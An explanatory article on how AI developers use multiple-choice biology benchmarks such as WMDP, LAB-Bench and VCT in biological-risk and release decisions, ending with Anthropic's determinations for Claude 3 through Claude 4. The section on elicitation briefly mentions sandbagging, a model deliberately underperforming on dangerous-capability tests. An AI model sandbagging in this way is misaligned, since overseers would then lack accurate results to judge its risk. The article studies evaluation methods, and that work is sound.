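# How AI Developers Use Multiple-Choice Biology Scores in Decisions About Biological Risk

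## Biology knowledge tests and the decisions they inform

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable AI models test new models for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Many of these tests are multiple-choice exams. Since 2023, developers have published scores from such exams and cited them when deciding who gets access to a model and with what restrictions.

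The models are large language models, general-purpose systems that learn from enormous collections of text. They learn biology because the text includes scientific papers, books and online discussions of the subject. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for focusing on biology among the many subjects a criminal might ask a model about. A virus can spread far beyond its first target, and the material obstacles have been shrinking as DNA synthesis gets cheaper and laboratory reagents come in standard kits. Anthropic considers the danger a low-probability, high-impact scenario. It also found that, as of July 2025, every frontier developer's safety framework referred to biological risk.

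### From threat model to safeguards

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to report its safety tests. Some companies call it a "model card" or "model report". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for such reports, notes that developers cite the results to support important claims about how risky a model is.

A safety framework is a standing policy that a developer applies across successive models. It lists the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and the safeguards each one requires. Anthropic published an early example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the first version paired levels of capability with required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place in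 time. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on such frameworks.

A release decision under such a framework starts from a threat model, an account of who might do harm and where an AI could help them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides the making of a biological weapon into six steps, and a test can target any of them: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification. The person matters as much as the step, because an amateur with a science degree lacks different things than a funded team with several PhDs.

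The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and deploy a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the second if it can stand in for the rare specialists whom even a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Other companies use different labels for their thresholds. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) compared the companies' frameworks and found that OpenAI's "High" level and Google DeepMind's first "critical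 capability level" described much the same help to amateurs as Anthropic's threshold at the time.

These thresholds are described in words and don't include test scores. Anthropic also writes that AI is moving too fast for the company to specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has reached a threshold.

Anthropic's staff can test snapshots of a model from various points in training, as well as a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. The version without safeguards matters because refusals hide a model's knowledge. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on one virology-related test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which left very little to score. SecureBio examined a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with the biological content filter switched off.

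Someone then has to judge what the model could help people do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, gives an example. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

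The safeguards follow from the judgement. Fable 5.1 is open to the general public and blocks certain tasks in high-risk areas of biology, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes those blocks for vetted people and organisations. A block need not mean silence. With the earlier Fable 5, as the company explains in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, requests in fields such as virology and toxicology went to another of its models, Opus 5, instead. (Anthropic treats these fields as dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves medicine and weapons.)

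The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were sufficiently far from the thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. Under a rule like that, a worrying test result does not by itself keep a model off the market, but it changes which safeguards the developer must put in place before release.

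### The three public tests

Ho and Berg examined biological testing at eight AI companies and found that three publicly described benchmarks were used most often. They define a benchmark as a fixed set of questions that a computer can grade. The three benchmarks were built for quite different purposes, and their questions reflect this.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) came from a consortium of academics and consultants that included the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and SecureBio. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes thousands of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which cost more than $200,000 to produce. The biology part that developers now run, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions with four options each, so random guessing scores about 25%. Human experts score about 60%, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level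 Virology Skills* (2025).

Li and colleagues also intended WMDP as a public test of "unlearning", which researchers needed to see whether the technique worked. Unlearning alters a finished model so that it loses a chosen body of knowledge. A user who talks the model out of its refusals would then still be unable to get that knowledge from it. The team's own unlearning method lowered the score of one open model, Yi-34B, on the biology questions from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to guessing.

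A public test can't include hazardous knowledge, so the question writers asked about neighbouring topics, earlier steps and separate components, and outside experts flagged anything too sensitive to print. The team gave the 122 withdrawn biology questions privately to two models, before and after unlearning, and accuracy was similar to that on the public set. This is decent evidence that the milder questions track the more dangerous ones. It is weaker evidence about a model's ability to help make weapons, since both sets are written exams of the same kind. Ho and Berg thought many of the questions read like a science quiz. Li and colleagues themselves put more weight on a low score than on a high one, because a model that has the facts may still be unable to combine them.

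LAB-Bench, the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, has nothing to do with weapons. The research organisation FutureHouse released it in 2024 to measure whether AI could be useful to working biologists. Safety teams borrowed four parts of it:

- ProtocolQA presents a laboratory procedure into which the question writer has introduced an error, and the model has to troubleshoot it.
- SeqQA consists of formulaic tasks on biological sequences such as DNA.
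- Cloning Scenarios covers the planning of molecular cloning, the joining and copying of pieces of DNA.
- FigQA tests whether a model can interpret a figure from a scientific paper.

All four parts were multiple-choice. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, the benchmark's successor, say this was a concession they made to keep grading easy. Blind guessing yields an average score of one divided by the number of options, or 25% with four options. Human experts averaged 79% on ProtocolQA, according to AI Frontiers. No single expert figure covers all four parts, and Laurent and colleagues attach caveats to the human results on Cloning Scenarios in particular.

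This has some bearing on weapons, because a person who can't get an ordinary experiment to work won't get a dangerous one to work either. But Ho and Berg doubt that errors planted by a question writer resemble the ones people make in the lab. They also point out that an attacker could look up the correct version of a public procedure.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes closest to measuring the skills that a real biological threat would involve. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed it with 57 virologists, many of whom drew on practical problems from their own experiments, and published it in 2025. Its 322 questions, many with images, are about problems in virology lab work, and the writers tried to make them impossible to answer by searching the web. They target tacit knowledge, which is know-how that experienced people seldom write down. SecureBio chose methods with dual-use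 potential but left out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material, so VCT is still a proxy for risk. Ho and Berg rate it substantially more informative about real risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench.

Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on VCT, and that is on questions from their own specialties. Models that can't take images sit a text-only portion, for which the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an expert score of 21.1%. (That report counts 279 questions in the full benchmark, against SecureBio's 322, so more than one version seems to be in circulation.)

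### What the format does to the score

Much of the gap between the expert scores of 60%, 79% and 22.1% probably comes from the way VCT poses its questions, so the scores should not be read as a ranking of how well experts know the three subjects. A harmless example can show how the wording of a question affects scores.

A single-select question might describe a baker who stirs dried yeast and a little sugar into water and sees no bubbles an hour later. The test-taker picks the most likely cause from four options: the water had just boiled, the bowl was made of glass, the sugar was brown, or the spoon was wooden. Only the first is correct, and a test-taker who knows nothing about yeast and guesses at random has a one in four chance of picking it.

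In multiple-select form, the question becomes which of these could explain the failure: the water had just boiled, the yeast was ten years old, a large handful of salt went in with the sugar, or the bowl was made of glass. The correct answer is the first three, and any other selection scores zero. Four statements allow 15 non-empty selections, so a blind guess succeeds less than 7% of the time. Five statements allow 31, which lowers the chance to about 3%.

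In the open-ended version, the test-taker has no options to choose from and must explain what might have gone wrong and how the baker could find out. A human or machine grader checks the answer against a list of points, such as that heat kills yeast and that a second batch made with lukewarm water would show whether heat was the cause.

Guessing explains only part of the difference. If someone who knows a fair amount about yeast judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, they have about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of getting all four right. In the single-select version, the same person only has to find the right answer more plausible than the three wrong ones, and ruling out two of those leaves a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

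SecureBio recommends the multiple-select format for VCT and used it for the expert baseline, but developers have not always done the same. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a case in which OpenAI reported single-select results for its model o3 and the earlier o1. Both scored 59%. When SecureBio ran the two models in multiple-select form, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. OpenAI had used an early variant with slightly different questions, which makes the results slightly less comparable, but the most likely explanation is that the single-select format was too easy to show the difference between the models.

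Ho and Berg note that multiple-select questions on VCT were harder for models than either alternative, although one might expect open-ended questions to be the hardest.

### Why developers use them

Developers use multiple-choice biology tests mostly because they are cheap. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* puts the cost of developing a benchmark at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the cost of a human trial large enough to trust at millions. Running a finished benchmark on another model costs a fraction of the development cost. SecureBio makes benchmarks, so it has an interest in this comparison, but the gap is so wide that benchmarks would still be cheaper even if the estimates were heavily skewed in their favour.

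Multiple-choice tests are cheap and graded by computer, so a developer can run the same questions on successive snapshots of a model during training and watch for a jump in the score. Laboratory trials can't be repeated that often, and SecureBio thinks researchers might manage one a year. Developers also have little time for testing. McCaslin and colleagues describe teams carrying out and reviewing these tests under intense pressure from commercial release schedules.

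A public test also appeals to developers because it lets them compare their model with others. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists a WMDP-Bio score of 78.1% for the model under review, next to 83.2%, 86.3% and 86.4% for three models that were already available. The report could conclude from these scores that its model was on par with or below its peers, without settling how dangerous any of the four might be. A private test would not have allowed this comparison. The comparison depends on everyone using the same questions in the same format, and the two results for o3 show that readers can't assume this.

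By Ho and Berg's count, benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations in mid-2025, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Scores have risen greatly since the first of these tests appeared, and *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative.

### The other kinds of evidence

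SecureBio ranks the evidence about AI and biological weapons by how convincing it is. Theoretical argument sits at the bottom, tests of the model alone come above it, and trials with people in real laboratories come higher still. (Only an actual attack or near miss would rank above those.) Besides multiple-choice exams, developers draw on four kinds:

- Open-ended questions require the model to produce an answer with no options to choose from. SecureBio's World Class Bio has 96, on knowledge that only a handful of specialists possess.
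- In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model freely and try to draw dangerous help out of it. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 to probe its knowledge and its refusals.
- Agentic tasks give the model software tools and a piece of work to complete, such as writing the code that runs a laboratory robot.
- Human trials measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than with existing tools such as internet search. Anthropic ran a small one in a real laboratory in 2024, with eight participants and basic procedures, and saw no sign of uplift, though the people who had only the internet did surprisingly well too.

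## How a test score is turned into a claim about risk

Turning a biology exam score into a claim about public safety requires an argument that connects the two. The usual argument is that a model with a low score lacks a dangerous ability. Writers on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, call this an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would probably rely on it, and that developers would need a different argument once their models crossed dangerous capability thresholds.

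In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out evaluations from rule-in evaluations. If a model misses the performance target on a rule-out evaluation, the company concludes that the model is still below the capability threshold. Anthropic uses rule-in evaluations to identify models that have crossed a threshold. They require consistently strong performance, which is a higher bar, and they are harder to run because they typically involve human uplift trials. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out evaluations.

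### The argument from a low score

With every step written out, the rule-out argument looks like this:

1. A model can't give dangerous help with a biological weapon unless it has certain knowledge.
2. The test measures that knowledge.
3. The testers got the model to perform at its best.
4. The model scored low.

Therefore the model lacks the dangerous capability. If all four statements are true, so is the conclusion, but each of them can fail.

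Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that a failed test is reassuring only if nobody could do the dangerous thing without the knowledge needed to pass. If the testers missed a route to a weapon, a model could fail their test and still help someone along that route. So the testers need to understand the possible routes as well as an attacker would. Barnett and Thiergart think this may be achievable for human misuse, though it gets harder if the attacker could be a well-resourced state.

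The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives an example in which developers agree that coming up with ideas for novel threats is a bottleneck, and test models for that ability. A model that fails the test could still help an attacker in other ways that nobody tested. An attacker could also combine a model that is good at ideas with one that is good at details, even though each fails when tested alone.

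The test may also miss the knowledge it is supposed to measure, either because it doesn't cover the relevant facts or because its format obscures partial knowledge. On the multiple-select questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, a model that gets most of an answer right scores the same as one that gets none of it right.

The premise that testers saw the model at its best is probably the hardest to be sure of. It depends on elicitation, the prompting, tools and repeated attempts they use to bring out the model's abilities. Anthropic conceded in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, that nobody could truly put an upper limit on what a generative model can do. Testers may write poor prompts, withhold a tool that an attacker would have, or mistake a refusal for ignorance. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which works through an inability argument for cyberattacks,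 separates such lapses from sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

*Safety Cases* (2024) describes testing for hidden ability by giving the model a little extra training on the test tasks and seeing whether it quickly learns to do them. If it does, it probably had the ability already. Failure to learn is some evidence that the model lacks the ability, but researchers don't understand this kind of training well enough to know how reliably it brings out what a model can do.

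In testing, a developer only needs to match the effort that the attackers it worries about could realistically make. But people keep finding better prompts and tools after a model's release, so the Forum suggests allowing for future improvement, or treating a test result as valid only for a limited time.

People can disagree about what counts as a model's best performance. On a SecureBio test of creative biology, Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but it reached 0.81 when Anthropic counted only the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker wouldn't know which of the 30 answers was right. That assumption is fair for an attacker who can't check the answers, but weaker for one who has the means to try several.

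The same worry arose with Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026. For one biological design task, Anthropic told human participants to spend no more than two to three hours and gave the model a budget of one million tokens (short pieces of text a model reads and writes). The outside report *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. It still agreed that the model was unlikely to have reached Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, since most of the case rested on other tests.

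Finally, a score may be low by chance or because it was judged by a questionable standard. One of Anthropic's tests for Claude 4 had only 33 questions, so each counted for about three percentage points. Anthropic also considered the scoring unreliable because human experts graded the answers. *Safety case template for frontier AI* warns that evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks that the model does badly on.

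### Why a high score does not show danger

Even if dangerous help requires certain knowledge, it doesn't follow that a model with that knowledge can give dangerous help. Similarly, someone who fails the written part of a driving test isn't ready to drive, but passing it doesn't require ever having driven a car.

Ho and Berg call a high score on these benchmarks "highly ambiguous", while a low one is a good sign. Written exams don't test the manual skill that people acquire by doing experiments, or account for access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to get without anyone noticing. It's unclear how much these obstacles reduce the risk from a high-scoring model. Many people already have access to such laboratories, and Ho and Berg found that virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles. Anthropic writes in its system card that it is unsure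 how much hands-on skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge.

A high score may not even show that a model knows biology. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP-Bio questions, so a test-taker who knows no biology could score 42% by always picking it, against 25% for guessing at random. Options like "All of the above" are also right most of the time. The researchers tested a small Google model, gemma-2b-it, with the four options in all 24 possible orders. It answered 172 questions correctly in every order, and it still did so for 39 of them when the researchers removed the question and showed it only the options.

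*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested three models by showing them only the answer options, without the questions. All three picked the correct answer on 405 of the test's 1,273 questions, or about 32%. Three models guessing independently would all be right on about 20. The researchers classed the 405 as answerable through shortcuts and kept the other 868 as a more robust version of the test.

Some of the 405 may be better questions than this suggests. *BenchMarker* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can answer without seeing the question. If the choices include a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine, the model might choose the soda can because it's the only drink, or it might work out that the question is probably about recycling, which takes some knowledge of the subject.

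Shortcuts are much less of a problem for the rule-out argument. If a model scores low even with hints, its score probably still overstates its knowledge of biology. But shortcuts also raise some harmless models' scores too high for the developer to rule out risk.

In one respect, it's easier to show an ability than to rule it out. *Safety Cases* notes that a developer can prove that a model can do a task by having it do the task, whereas after a failure it's always possible that better prompting would have worked. Rule-in evaluations can still be harder to run, as Anthropic remarks, because a success only proves that the model can do that particular task. It's hard to find a task so close to real weapons work that success would show the model can help with it, and a multiple-choice exam is not nearly close enough.

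### An example with invented numbers

How far a test result should change a developer's mind depends on how often dangerous and harmless models would get that result. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass the test 95% of the time and a harmless one 30% of the time. (To pass means to reach the score that worries the developer, so a pass is bad news.)

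Of 1,000 models in this position, 200 would be dangerous and 800 harmless. Of the dangerous models, 190 would pass and 10 would fail. Of the harmless ones, 240 would pass and 560 would fail. Of the 570 models that fail, 10 are dangerous, so a fail nearly rules out danger, lowering its probability from 20% to about 2%. Of the 430 that pass, 190 are dangerous, so a pass raises the probability to about 44%, which means the model is still more likely to be harmless than dangerous.

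Now suppose the test is so easy that harmless models also pass 95% of the time. The chance then stays at 20% whether a model passes or fails. The test is saturated, meaning that models score so high that it no longer separates safer ones from more dangerous ones.

Even with the original test, poor elicitation could make dangerous models fail 30% of the time instead of 5%. Then 60 dangerous models would fail along with the 560 harmless ones, so a model that failed would still have about a 10% chance of being dangerous. A developer who didn't notice the problem would believe the chance was 2%.

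A rule-in test is one that hardly any harmless models can pass, so a pass is strong evidence that a model is dangerous. If only half of the dangerous models can pass it, a fail is fairly weak evidence that a model is harmless.

| Invented case | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good rule-out test | 95% | 30% | about 2% | about 44% |
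| Saturated test | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |
| Poor elicitation | 70% | 30% | about 10% | about 37% |
| Rule-in test | 50% | 2% | about 11% | about 86% |

Developers don't know any of these percentages for their real tests. They choose the starting figure by judgement, and nobody has a collection of models known to be dangerous on which to measure pass rates. Adding tests helps, but less than the arithmetic might imply if the same weak prompting lowered the scores on all of them.

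### Choosing the score that counts

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) observes that every current capability threshold in this area uses the word "significant", "meaningful" or "material" to describe uplift, which leaves developers to judge what the word means. To use a test, they need a score threshold, which is the result they treat as a sign that a model may have reached the capability threshold. The Claude 4 system card shows several ways of choosing a score threshold.

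Anthropic sometimes used an expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same test. For the Virology Capabilities Test, a model reached the threshold if it matched or beat the experts' average. For LAB-Bench, it had to do at least as well as people on each of the four parts. The Frontier Model Forum reasons in its report on capability assessments that if a novice with a model still performs well below expert level, the lack of expertise remains an obstacle. This assumes that help below expert level isn't dangerous enough to matter. The baseline also depends on the conditions under which the experts took the test, such as how much time they had and whether they could look things up.

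*Safety case template for frontier AI* recommends testing less skilled people too. In its cyber example, evaluators would measure what a non-expert and an apprentice could each achieve with only internet search. A model that raised the non-expert to the apprentice's level would be giving real help, even if both remained far below an expert.

A fixed percentage is a simpler threshold. For long virology tasks that a model carried out with software tools, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as a rule-out and one above 80% as a rule-in, with further evaluation for anything in between. The middle zone is useful because the developer doesn't have to treat 49% and 51% as opposite results. But a round number has no natural connection to what an attacker could do.

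Anthropic also combined the two methods by setting a threshold of matching or beating experts on more than 80% of its 33 questions about biological weapons.

When there is no baseline or sensible percentage to judge a score against, a developer can compare the new model with the previous one. The creative biology test had no finished human baseline, so Anthropic counted a score on par with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as weak evidence for a rule-out. The Forum considers such comparisons reasonable while models are far from a capability threshold, since even a large measurement error wouldn't hide a dangerous model. Close to the threshold, a small gain in score could reflect real progress towards a dangerous capability.

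Anthropic warned that comparing each new model with its predecessor can create a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold. For that reason, it declined to treat the creative biology result as a strong rule-out. For example, if five models in a row each scored four points more than the one before, every comparison would look unremarkable, yet the last model would be 20 points above the starting point. Comparing each new model with the same earlier model would reveal the total increase, but the developer would still have to decide how large an increase is too much.

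### Safety margins and early warnings

A developer can set the score threshold below the level that worries it, which makes a fail more reassuring but causes more false alarms. In the invented example, suppose 99% of dangerous models and 50% of harmless ones pass the lower threshold. A fail then reduces the chance that a model is dangerous to about 0.5%, but a pass raises it only to about 33%.

Margins also cover the time between tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for testing whenever effective compute (roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. The company aimed to have its tests trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute expected to reach the level of concern. A model that narrowly missed the trigger could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still be a factor of 1.5 short of that level. To set this margin, the developer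 has to forecast which exam score corresponds to the sixfold gap. Anthropic has since replaced this policy. Under the current version, it publishes Risk Reports, with some redactions, and aims to have outsiders review them.

A rule-out is a developer's claim that the tested model lacks a capability. An early warning is a reason to test more closely or prepare safeguards, and a developer can act on it without believing that the model is dangerous. One exam can serve both purposes. The 2023 policy described a simple multiple-choice test as a possible first stage, with more thorough testing only for models that did well on it. A 44% chance that a model is dangerous would be an excellent reason to test it further, even though it would be poor proof of danger.

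Barnett and Thiergart point out that an early warning works only if the ability that triggers it appears before the dangerous one, and early enough for a test to catch it. They argue that nobody can currently show that either condition holds, and that the two abilities could appear together if they have a common cause.

Someone also has to act on an alarming test result. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause and analyse the risk. If it found that the test had been too cautious, it would write new tests and continue. This is a sensible response to a false alarm, but a developer under pressure could use the same procedure to dismiss a real one.

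Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning evaluations as the core of its risk assessment. In April 2026 it added "Tracked Capability Levels". According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger assessment and mitigation once a risk becomes significant, before it reaches a critical level.

### The case for harder tests

Luca Righetti, one of the researchers who examined the conflicting scores for OpenAI's o1 and o3, argued in 2024 that tests for dangerous capabilities were too easy. A model that fails is probably safe, but nobody can say whether a model that passes is dangerous. When a model passes a knowledge exam, sceptics can reply that recalling facts doesn't show it can help someone get an experiment to work. If it then passes a troubleshooting test, they can reply that an amateur wouldn't know what to ask. These objections are reasonable, so companies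 move on to a harder test, and the process repeats.

Righetti worried that models might soon match experts on every available test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify a disruptive response, such as pausing development. He proposed starting by asking what result would convince a sceptic. His "gold standard" was a large randomised trial in which people without expertise would try to produce a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have AI mentors and half only the internet. Each would get $50,000, a secure laboratory and perhaps three months. He accepted that such a trial might be impractical or unethical, but he wanted developers and critics to agree in advance on a test hard and realistic enough to settle whether to act.

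Even that trial would need a score threshold. Righetti asked whether a 5% success rate would be alarming enough, or whether it would take 50%. If both groups did well, the result would be frightening, but safeguards on the model would do little to reduce the danger. Failure on such a hard test would also be less reassuring than failure on an easy one, as the rule-in case in the table shows, so developers would still need their easier exams.

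*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a 2026 proposal, starts from the same imbalance but recommends the opposite response. A developer needs evidence about nearly the whole process of making a weapon, which it can't ethically test, to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, but only one missing step to conclude that it hasn't. The proposal would have developers commit in advance to measurable intermediate triggers, such as how quickly people finish a task with the model's help or how often an expert has to correct it. Partial evidence would then count in favour of stronger safeguards, and the developer would have to justify not adding them. This would be quicker and cheaper than Righetti's trial. It would suit modest precautions better than a pause in development, for which sceptics would probably still want the kind of proof he had in mind.

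## Anthropic's decisions from Claude 3 to Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had no biology test score to use when it first classified one of its models under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version of the policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorts models by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scheme loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. An ASL-2 model shows early signs of dangerous abilities but doesn't add significantly to the risk from search engines and textbooks. For example, it might provide information about weapons that no search engine would, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk that someone deliberately causes a catastrophe, and it needs much stronger safeguards.

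Anthropic placed Claude 2, its leading model at the time, at ASL-2. This was an estimate informed by red-teaming, because the company was still developing more systematic biology tests with outside experts. Anthropic warned of a real risk that the next generation of models would reach ASL-3.

The policy also required Anthropic to compare its models with search engines and textbooks, but not with other companies' language models, because otherwise each dangerous release would make the next one look harmless. In May 2025, Anthropic was still comparing its models with the tools available in 2023.

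### Claude 3

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 in three sizes, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. The model card, *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), describes the company's biology tests in about a page. After talking to experts, Anthropic had concluded that it couldn't define a strict pass mark for ASL-3 with much confidence, so it deliberately set a low one. If a model reached it, experts would discuss the result and staff would read the transcripts to see whether the risk was real, rather than moving the model to ASL-3 automatically.

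Either of two results would have triggered this review. One came from a human trial, in which people below expert level answered advanced questions relevant to biological weapons. The trigger was a gain in accuracy of more than 25% with the model, compared with Google alone. The other was a 25% jump over the older Claude 2.1, either on multiple-choice questions about harmful biological knowledge or on questions about viral design. A multiple-choice score could therefore have started a review of Claude 3 by itself. (Anthropic didn't specify whether it meant percentage points. If the older model had scored 40%, a 25% jump could mean reaching 50% or 65%.)

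Claude 3 Opus stayed below both triggers. It beat Claude 2.1 on the multiple-choice questions, but not by enough to reach a trigger, and did worse on biological design. In the human trial, people who used a version without safeguards were faster and slightly more accurate than people with only internet search. A version with safeguards made no difference. Anthropic gave no scores for any of these tests.

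The company also ran four public multiple-choice sets on general medicine and biomedical research (PubMedQA, BioASQ, USMLE and MedMCQA), but stated that it did not use them as indicators for ASL-3. This was sensible, because the PubMedQA scores would have made its most capable model, Opus, seem less worrying than the smaller Sonnet and Haiku. With no example questions provided, Opus scored 74.9%, Sonnet 79.7% and Haiku 78.5%.

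On these four general sets, Opus beat Claude 2.1 by up to about 10% but scored lower on two. Anthropic took this and the poor results on biological design as a sign that its testers might not have brought out everything the model could do. If so, inadequate testing could also have lowered the score on harmful biological knowledge, which was supposed to be reassuring. The company acknowledged that its results didn't comprehensively rule out risk and pointed to the extra margin in its thresholds. It released all three models at ASL-2, with the agreement of its expert consultants. It wrote that it was growing more confident in human trials as a measure of how much risk a model adds, and it relied on them more heavily the following year.

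### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

From October 2024, Anthropic required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use a biological weapon.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the multiple-choice results were mostly no longer reassuring. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports that the model surpassed the human baseline on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), as did its predecessor, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was already on the market. Anthropic's score threshold for this test was stricter at the time than the one it used for Claude 4. Human experts did well only in their own areas of virology, so the company would count the threshold as reached if a model performed at expert level in all of them. It did not state whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached the threshold.

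The model scored slightly above its predecessor on all four parts of LAB-Bench, the set of questions about ordinary laboratory work. Anthropic declared the test saturated for choosing a safety level and no longer considered it a valid rule-out.

Two other tests of the model alone were less alarming but inconclusive. The model beat experts on 17 of 33 open-ended questions about biological weapons, well below the 27 that would have worried the company. On a 13-part virology task that it carried out with software tools, it scored 69.7%, between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds.

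Anthropic nevertheless judged the model to be "sufficiently far away" from the threshold and released it at ASL-2. It based this judgement mainly on two controlled trials in which participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its safeguards. Staff at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

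Outside participants hired through the company Sepal averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it. Anthropic's own employees averaged 27% and 57%. Both groups did about 2.1 times as well with the model. Before the trials, Anthropic had registered an average of 80% as a sign of ASL-3 capability, and it interpreted a score below 50% as meaning that several key steps were wrong. Its threat analysis suggested that a real-world improvement of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that an improvement of 5 times or more would add significant risk.

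The highest-scoring plan, written by an employee, received 91%, but every plan in the trials contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model for three days and also found that it made critical errors, although some experts noticed clear improvements in parts of its knowledge. Anthropic weighed these failures heavily.

Such errors are more reassuring than a low average score, because a plan that gets nine steps right and the tenth wrong still fails, even if it scores well on a rubric. But the error only stops an attacker who doesn't find it. Participants had two days and could not test anything, while Anthropic's threat model concerns long projects in which people repeatedly ask the model for help.

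The automated tests still had one use in this decision. Anthropic ran the human trials on an earlier snapshot and didn't repeat them on the final model. Instead, staff checked that the final model's scores on all the automated tests fell within the range of the earlier snapshot's. Anthropic reasoned that if they did, the trial results would probably still apply. A saturated test is less useful for this check because two snapshots with different abilities can both score near the maximum.

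Anthropic took longer than usual to decide on a safety level for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team tests a model and writes a report, which the Alignment Stress Testing team criticises. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide on the safety level. The early results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were complicated enough that the two teams went through several extra rounds of reporting and criticism. Anthropic also warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards, and it sped up work on them.

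### Test results for Claude 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. It had run mostly the same tests on both. The last three rows of the table concern ASL-4, the next level up, which is for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme.

| Test | Score threshold | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
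|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control group's score; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Questioning by Deloitte specialists | None; written judgement | Substantially more risk in some steps | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |
| Long virology task 1 | Rule-out below 50%, rule-in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
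| VCT | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | 27 questions at or above expert level | 17 | 17 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | A workable design that also evades several screening methods | Not met | Not met |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | Human level on all four | Met on three | Approaching human level |
| Creative biology (ASL-4) | Weak rule-out if on par with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which scored 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
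| Six computational biology tasks (ASL-4) | Lower and upper bound for each | Clearly below the lower bound on four | Clearly below the lower bound on four |
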